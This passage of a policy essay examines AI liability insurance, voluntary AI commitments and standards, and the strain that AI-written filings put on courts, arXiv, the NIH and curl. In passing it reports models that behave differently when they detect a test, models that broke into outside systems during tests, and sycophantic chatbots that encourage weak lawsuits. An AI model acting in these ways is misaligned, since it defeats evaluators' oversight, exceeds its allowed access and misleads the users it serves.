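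Unlike these insurers, AI insurers have few past losses to learn from, and models change so often that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risk. If the chance of the $5 million chatbot claim could be anything from 0.5% to 8%, the expected loss is between $25,000 and $400,000. An insurer loses money if it guesses too low and customers if it guesses too high.

Losses that happen together are a bigger problem. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with the same 2% risk. If their chatbots fail independently, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $100 million. It would get more than 35 claims less than once in a thousand years. If all 1,000 chatbots instead run on one model, and a single fault would make them all fail, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $5 billion in the other. An insurer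 with only enough money for independent failures would then go bankrupt. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of losses caused by one AI provider.

Supporters reply that insurers don't have to wait for claims. They can put a chatbot through thousands of simulated conversations in a day, whereas a boiler inspector could not test a customer's boiler until it burst. Insurers can also cap each policy, limit how many customers they cover that depend on the same model, and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. These measures are sensible for ordinary errors but work less well for rare failures that simulated conversations would miss, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

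Cyber insurance is the closest recent experiment, and its results are disappointing. Josephine Wolff's *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) describes how insurers struggled for years to work out which security measures reduced losses, and did little to improve their customers' security. Within a year or two of a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many began to require basic protections such as a second login step. They reacted much faster than most legislatures, but they too had waited for heavy losses.

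No insurer could cover a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. The company responsible would also have little reason to buy such cover, because it would be bankrupt whether it caused $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each large plant, and must all contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The insurers inspect plants to limit their own losses, even though a very large accident would cost far more than they could pay. But this arrangement exists because Congress made the insurance compulsory, so extending it to AI would first require the kind of statute that private regulation is supposed to replace.

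In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. If an accident did $10 million of damage but the same conduct had carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the additional damages would be $100 million. Developers would then pay for dangerous conduct while they could still afford to. The proposal requires a judge or jury to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If they put it at one in 1,000 instead, the additional damages for the same accident would be $1 billion.

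## Do standards, codes and voluntary commitments fill the gap?

Governments and companies can agree on a voluntary code without waiting for a legislature to vote or an injured person to sue. Non-binding rules like these, known as soft law, already make up most of the rules for AI in many countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls soft law "the hardest working tier". Of the 101 documents it studied, only six were regulations made under a statute, and only 32 of the recommendations came from a body with the power to enforce them.

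### Marchant's case for soft law

Gary Marchant, one of the best-known writers on the pacing problem, is also a leading advocate of soft law. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) argued that almost any organisation can write a code, revise it without formal rulemaking and try several versions at once. A code can also address concerns outside a regulator's legal powers and apply across borders, wherever people choose to follow it.

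He still called soft law a "second best solution", because careful companies are more likely to comply than careless ones. A company can also use a vague code to look responsible while changing nothing.

Marchant proposes enforcing voluntary standards indirectly. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he gives the example of stem cell research, which the top journals publish only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Researchers who ignore the standards have trouble publishing, so the standards work without a regulator. Insurers, funders and customers can impose similar conditions. But he concedes that AI is a harder case, because companies would have to give up profits to follow some guidelines, such as those against using AI to manipulate people.

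His forecasts from 2019 have a mixed record. He expected no comprehensive AI regulation for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. The United States still has none, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without any disaster. He also reported that the IEEE, a large engineering society, planned to finish fourteen AI standards by the end of 2021. The one on algorithmic bias came out in January 2025, about eight years after work on it began.

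### What 634 programmes contained

In 2021 Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez published a survey of 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, which they summarise in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90% of the programmes dated from the last three years of that period. Governments had created 36% of them, so soft law was not only industry regulating itself.

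Only about 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing their aims. Even that figure overstates enforcement, because it counts staff training and internal committees as well as outside checks. Most of the programmes had little to enforce. According to *Soft law 2.0*, 54% were recommendations or strategies and 25% were lists of principles, while only 60 programmes were standards.

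These numbers describe AI governance before ChatGPT. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes Gutierrez and Marchant's prediction that soft law would dominate "for the foreseeable future", and measured by quantity, they were right. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies and criticizes such efforts for overlapping and competing. A company that can choose among competing standards may choose the least demanding one.

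### Who decides the text

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST first asked for public comments in July 2021 and released the framework in January 2023. It advises organisations to make someone responsible for AI risks, work out whom a system could affect, measure the risks and then manage them. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

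NIST added a supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024, nine months after President Biden's executive order asked for one. Few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly. But being easy to revise also makes the framework easy to politicise, and in July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it.

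In December 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks and audit itself, and an outside auditor can then certify it. A certificate is evidence of good procedures but doesn't show that any particular model is safe. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified, and its models broke into outside systems during tests the following year.

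| Document | Work began | Came out | Months | Who settled the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 | 13 appointed experts |
| NIST framework | July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 | NIST staff |
| First European harmonised standard under the AI Act | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 | Committee and national standards bodies |
| IEEE standard on algorithmic bias | 2017 | January 2025 | about 95 | Committee and ballot |

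The first European standard took two months longer than the AI Act, so soft law is not always faster than a statute. The two quick documents had a small group in charge that consulted widely but could settle disagreements itself. The two slow ones needed broad agreement among experts, many of whom work for competing companies. Four documents are too few to prove that needing consensus slows the work, but the pattern makes sense, since a committee that works by consensus has many of the problems of a legislature.

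### Why Europe's standards were late

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, if followed, creates a legal presumption that the matching EU rules are met. The AI Act requires, for example, that the data behind a high-risk system be "sufficiently representative". A standard is supposed to tell an engineer how to check that. Writing one normally takes five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
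2. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a draft in working groups.
3. The national bodies collect public comments and vote on the draft.
4. The working group deals with the comments, which can number in the hundreds, and the national bodies vote again.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only from then on.

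The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's timeline records that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. A standard on quality management came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

The standards were delayed partly because the Commission requested them more than a year before the AI Act was final. The experts were therefore writing standards for a law that legislators were still changing, and the Commission had to update its request in June 2025.

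The subject is also unusually difficult. Engineers know how to specify the thickness of a boiler plate but have much less practice specifying acceptable risks to people's rights. The experts could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, because it mainly covers how an organisation manages its own risks, whereas the AI Act protects the people an AI system affects.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the second vote if the first was positive. This saves months but gives up some of the consensus that is supposed to make a standard legitimate. Companies without a lawyer on every working group depend on that consensus to stop large rivals from writing the rules to suit themselves.

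The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. Marchant's argument assumes that soft law can make up for slow legislation, but here the soft law was late and helped delay legislation that had already passed.

### A code with a regulator behind it

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models went much better. The AI Act called for a code by May 2025 to help developers comply until standards exist. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts and finished the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

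The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it replaces some of the Act's vague phrases with numbers. For example, the Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and the chapter sets a deadline of two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days after a death.

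More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed by then.

A company that signs the Code can show that it meets the Act by following it, and the Commission says it will focus on whether signers do. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, and can expect more questions. Signing does not give a company the presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, so developers will probably rely on the Code for years.

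The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses it still faces a regulator that can fine it. Most of the 634 programmes in the 2021 survey had no regulator with comparable powers to back them.

### Pledges at the White House and in Seoul

The first major pledges on generative AI came less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

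The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore have kept releasing new models that the pledge didn't cover. The September version closed this loophole by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that would define intolerable levels of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, but several of the original signers, including Mistral, were not among them.

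A company can also rewrite its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. The clause makes explicit the main weakness of voluntary limits, which is that keeping them puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't.

### How well did companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

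The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined two months later. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

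A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets the same score as one that doesn't guard them. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for the other pledges. Other scores are too high. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies had no such products and got their points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average falls below 50%.

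The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. Every company reported what its models can do, but each had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and require companies to publish their evidence.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why voluntary commitments need to be precise. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for it about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental, a group of British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

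Newer audits measure slightly different things, but their results are no more encouraging. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety, and the highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep highly advanced AI under control. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though revised criteria account for part of the drop.

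Companies have made some progress internally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. It found that guidelines and toolkits have become more common, but many staff still lack the training and management support to use them. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, so the review's criticism is more convincing than its praise.

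### The September 2026 accord

Intrusions by AI models into outside systems led to new pledges. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

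Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from entering other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

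This is an improvement on 2023, when no checks were required. But the company hires the auditor, the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. Outsiders may therefore find this accord as hard to score as the last one.

Breaking the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as solved. The review of new models that Trump ordered in June was also voluntary. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that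 the order gave national security agencies 30 days to examine a model but no power to block its release.

The accord originally had no deadlines. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the six companies (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

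The "key areas" that the controls must monitor remain undefined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). There is also no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider had tested any of the controls. Auditors who start work in early 2027 would still be about a year ahead of the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

Voluntary rules tend to work better when companies expect the government to impose stricter ones otherwise. American video-game publishers created their rating system in the 1990s to keep the government from imposing one. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators can use the prospect of regulation to make AI companies build up their safety work. A president who opposes regulation makes that threat less credible, though state laws and a new Congress may partly restore its credibility.

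### How soft law becomes binding

A statute can turn a voluntary practice into a duty. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became compulsory for large developers in California in January 2026, and a developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million. Texas's gentler AI law, also in force since January, gives a company a defence if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI supplement and discovers a violation through its own internal review.

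Contracts can also attach penalties to voluntary standards without new legislation. *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (Gutierrez, The Regulatory Review, 2022) discusses how buyers could use soft-law standards when they purchase AI. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. The US Defense Department requires many contractors to follow a NIST security standard and report their own scores, which can range from −203 to 110. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported 104, but an outside consultant later put its score at −142. The company did not correct the figure for almost a year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

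Marchant suggested that the FTC could also use consumer law, treating a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. In principle, that would apply to the White House pledges, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a pledge as vague as "empowering trust and safety teams". Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

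Courts can also use a voluntary standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Plaintiffs in data-breach cases already cite NIST's cybersecurity framework for this purpose, according to the trade site Forkast, which expects NIST's new work on AI agents to be used the same way. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys court decisions on the subject and argues that debates about AI standards focus too much on regulators and too little on tort lawsuits.

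Marchant (2025) proposes that for self-driving cars, following a private safety standard should partly protect a manufacturer in court, and ignoring one should count partly against it. Limiting the protection is important because an industry that writes its own standards could otherwise excuse itself from liability. American courts have long guarded against this. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

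## Can courts, agencies and journals cope with AI-written submissions?

AI puts pressure on many institutions that don't regulate it. Anyone can ask a chatbot to write a lawsuit, complaint, grant application or scientific paper, and someone at a court, agency or journal then has to read it.

NCSC, a research centre for American state courts, gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel her bathroom and got nothing. She explains this to a chatbot in a few sentences and gets back a petition she can file after minor changes. Previously she would have needed a lawyer or several evenings of research, and many people in her position would have given up. That effort kept the number of lawsuits down, although nobody had designed it to. AI has removed much of the effort of writing, but a clerk or judge still needs about as long to read the result.

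### A small rise, a long wait

Suppose a court can decide 100 cases a week and new cases arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 arrivals a week, a case takes 1/20 of a week on average, or a quarter of a working day. With 95 arrivals, an increase of 19%, it takes four times as long, which is 1/5 of a week or a full working day. With 99 arrivals, it takes a whole week. The time rises so sharply because cases come in bursts, and a court with little spare capacity takes a long time to work through each burst. Above 100 arrivals, the formula no longer applies because the court never catches up. At 110 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by 520 cases a year for as long as the rate lasts.

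Longer documents can cause as much delay as more documents. If each case takes 10% longer to read, a court that could handle 100 cases a week can handle only about 91. If it receives 95 a week, a one-day wait becomes a backlog that keeps growing.

Real lawsuits take months or years, mostly because the parties need time to prepare, so the model doesn't predict actual waiting times. But it does explain why a court can seem to cope for years and then suddenly stop coping. It also shows that a court close to its limit can shorten its waits a lot by handling a small share of cases more quickly.

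### Suing without a lawyer

The best evidence comes from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs representing themselves ("pro se") filed 11.3% of these cases, and the share had barely moved in 14 years. Since then it has averaged 16.9%, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found almost the same rise in 4.5 million cases.

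The timing fits AI as a cause fairly well. The share rose faster after ChatGPT came out, without an immediate jump, as one would expect if people gradually learned what chatbots could do. The pattern remained when Cohen-Sasson allowed for the pandemic and for differences between districts and types of case, but this evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the rise.

For more direct evidence, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in two categories, civil rights and a mixed group of claims under other statutes. AI-written text tends to have sentences of similar length, a more varied vocabulary and certain words that chatbots overuse. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on these three signs, averaged the ranks and flagged complaints above a fixed threshold. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also crossed the threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the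 share of them that did. After this correction, 13.9% of complaints written without a court template looked AI-written.

That is too few to explain the whole increase. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases per quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. The comparison is rough because the text sample covers only two categories. Some people probably get advice from a chatbot and then write the complaint themselves, which can't be detected from the text, and something other than AI may account for part of the rise.

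Other estimates of AI use are higher. Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints and found that the share flagged as AI text grew from almost nothing to more than 18% in 2026, according to the abstract in Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*. State courts handle nearly all American cases, and KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties. More than a third of the lawsuits not about debt collection showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The researchers had to calibrate their own method because ordinary AI detectors work poorly on legal vocabulary and boilerplate.

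Total civil filings in federal courts rose by only 2.9% between Cohen-Sasson's two periods, because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases. The extra work comes mainly from activity within each case. Shah and Levy counted the entries that courts log for filings, orders and other events, and found that entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen by 158% by 2025. The cases were not ending any faster. In the queue model, this corresponds to falling capacity more than to rising arrivals.

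Judges have started to complain openly about AI-written filings. Three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In October an appeal judge in British Columbia told litigants that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). American state courts have little room to absorb more work. Speakers at a conference said that some state judges face more than 100 cases in a morning, and that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

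Some of the most striking increases in court caseloads are weak evidence of AI's effect. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented people to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier, but its figures do not link the increase to AI (EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026)). Colorado's federal court expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 this year, in large part because of immigration petitions (Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026)).

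### Who gains from the extra lawsuits?

AI seems to make a complaint look better without making it more likely to succeed. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged had about six legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Nearly half of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of unflagged cases.

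Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at legal language than at drawing those facts out of a client. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade people that a hopeless claim is strong. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also leaves out cases that are still open, including many recent ones. Only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, too few to compare how often plaintiffs won.

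People can benefit even when the success rate is low. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from about 20% of self-represented cases before AI to 23% afterwards, and dismissals from 60% to 63%. Applying those rates to Cohen-Sasson's case counts gives a rise in settlements from about 830 to 1,480 a quarter, and in dismissals from about 2,490 to 4,050. That is about 2.4 extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Some defendants settle weak claims to save legal costs, so not all of the 650 extra settlements went to people with a good case, but some very probably did.

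Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets Shah and Levy's data as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer, though Shah and Levy drew a different conclusion. About 79% of the plaintiffs with flagged complaints did not appear earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70% of the other plaintiffs, so a few habitual litigants using chatbots cannot explain the pattern. Even plaintiffs whose cases are dismissed have had a hearing of sorts, which many people value.

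On Cohen-Sasson's figures, the number of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from the filing fee because of low income rose by nearly a third, from roughly 1,760 a quarter to 2,310. But their share of all self-represented plaintiffs fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the poorest litigants have not gained most.

### Invented citations

The best-known failure of AI in court is the invented citation. In June 2023 a New York judge punished two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with such material. It held an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, most of them involving people without a lawyer.

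AI hallucinations in legal filings may have peaked. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models. He does not think invented citations are a major problem, "all things considered".

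The decline is probably smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 decisions in the database are from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the database held at the end of December. Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after courts issue them, so the counts for the latest quarters will grow too.

Judges would not necessarily have less work if AI invented fewer citations. An invented case is the easiest AI error to catch, because anyone can look it up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. Checking whether a real case supports an argument requires reading the case. As models improve and invent fewer cases, judges lose an easy way to spot a careless filing.

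In biomedical science, invented references are still becoming more common. ChatAI describes a *Lancet* study of 2.5 million papers, in which the share with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

### Two papers a month, six applications a year

arXiv, a free website where scientists post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and took eight years to double that number. It then took only two years to double again, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Those papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Volunteer moderators decide whether each paper may appear. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many poor papers. Other authors'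 work can wait for days or weeks as a result.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It called the limit a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation. Submissions still reached another record that month, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The record does not prove that the cap failed. October is usually busy, and submissions rose by 4% between September and October this year, compared with about a sixth in 2024. The cap may therefore have held some papers back, though one month is too little to tell. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted that co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

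The NIH introduced a cap a year earlier, and since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, with a few exceptions for training and conference grants. It said that some researchers had been submitting large numbers of applications, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NIH to Limit AI Use* (2025). One had sent more than 40 in a single round, according to Almeida's *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (2026), a post on the website of a company that sells AI tools for grant writing.

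According to a news summary on Ground News, the NIH limit affects 1.3% of applicants. It therefore burdens few people, but it can still help. If 13 of 1,000 applicants sent ten applications each and the rest sent one, a cap of six would remove 52 of the 1,117 applications, or just under 5%. In the queue described earlier, a fall of that size from 95 arrivals a week would cut the average time nearly in half.

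### Planning objections, appeals and bug reports

Evidence on public administration is much thinner, because agencies rarely record whether people used AI to write their submissions. US federal agencies received about 1.5 million information requests in fiscal 2024, a quarter more than the year before. But most went to the Department of Homeland Security, where people often request their own immigration files, so AI is not the obvious explanation for the increase. In Britain, a service called Objector was selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45 by late 2025. Professional-looking objections are therefore cheap to buy, but the price does not show how many councils have received them.

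Complaints about public bodies often go to an ombudsman, whose staff have to look at every complaint before choosing which to investigate. England's local government ombudsman received about 18,000 complaints and enquiries in 2023–24 and investigated only a minority in detail. If AI made complaints easier to write, the extra work would fall mostly on this initial screening.

More appeals over benefits could be a good thing. In recent years British tribunals have decided about two-thirds of hearings on the main disability benefit in the claimant's favour, although most people refused the benefit never reach a tribunal. If AI helped more of them appeal, the backlog would grow, but many of the new appellants would deserve to win.

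A better-documented case is curl, a small project that makes a free program for transferring data, which billions of devices contain. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported genuine security flaws, and by mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, then complained that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI text that described nonexistent flaws in convincing detail. Three or four people might each spend between half an hour and three hours on a single report. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

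The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, Stenberg said that worthless reports had become less common, but so many good ones were arriving that they took up hours of his day. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were only after money, and AI models had also become better at finding real flaws. People who use curl benefit because these flaws can be fixed, but Stenberg's queue was no shorter.

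### What each defence costs honest users

| Defence | Example | Main weakness | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Two papers a month at arXiv | Co-authors can take turns | Productive people have to wait |
| Fee | About $400 to file a US federal lawsuit | Does not stop people with money | Poor people may give up a good claim |
| Identity check | A new arXiv author needs an established author's endorsement | A real person can still submit too much | Newcomers may know nobody who can endorse them |
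| Penalty | Fines for invented citations, bans for careless papers | Somebody has to find the error first | Everyone has to check more carefully |
| AI triage | Software that sorts or checks court filings | Makes mistakes of its own | An unusual but valid claim may go to the wrong pile |

Submission caps suit institutions where most people submit little. They are harder to justify in a court, because someone with three real disputes has a right to a decision on each. Even at arXiv, Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that volunteers' available time now determines how much scientists can publish there. The cap restricts researchers who use AI to do sound work faster as much as those who use it to produce padding.

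Fees do the most harm to people with justified claims. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunals in 2013. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees were not mainly keeping out bad claims. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. Courts can waive fees for people on low incomes, as American federal courts do, but someone then has to read the waiver applications.

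arXiv used to let new authors in if they had an academic email address, and has asked for an endorsement since January 2026. This helps against fake accounts and strangers with no training, but an independent researcher in a poor country may find an endorsement harder to get than a publishable result. Identity checks do little for courts, where litigants already have to give their names.

Penalties are at least aimed at people who did something wrong. In late April and early May 2026, Charlotin's database recorded lawyers paying between $1,000 and $17,200 over invented citations, while most people without a lawyer received only a warning. Since May, arXiv has threatened a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI text. The NIH can end a grant over improper use of AI, according to CITI Program, a provider of research-ethics training. But critics quoted in Inside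 Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubt that arXiv's staff can look for offenders among so many papers. The NIH uses AI-detection software, which makes the search easier but could lead the agency to accuse people who wrote every word themselves.

Even a careful lawyer who pays for a specialist tool can get false information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Lawyers must also track rules on disclosing AI use. Court systems or bar associations in 38 states have issued some kind of AI policy, according to R Street, a think tank. A federal court in northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Checking whether a citation exists costs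 less than requiring disclosure, and it catches fake citations whether a person or an AI wrote them. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for this, which matter most to people who cannot afford a legal database.

AI triage is the only one of these defences that increases capacity instead of discouraging submissions. In the queue model, raising capacity from 100 cases a week to 115 shortens the wait as much as cutting arrivals from 95 to 80, without anyone having to give up a claim. Stanford researchers are working with the Los Angeles court on software that checks default judgments, which are entered when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, and on a tool that directs people without a lawyer to suitable help (Lynch). Courts will probably adopt such tools more slowly than litigants adopt chatbots, because courts have to go through public procurement and show that the tools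 are reliable. Litigants can also adapt, by having a chatbot rewrite a complaint until it passes a check by a similar model. Triage is therefore safer when it checks facts that the litigant cannot rewrite, such as whether a cited case exists or a deadline has passed.

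## Can governments still learn what the public thinks?

Courts and journals mostly lose time to AI-written submissions. Governments can also be misled, because they read what people send partly to find out what the public wants. A fake comment or survey answer can give an official a false idea of how many people hold a view and who those people are.

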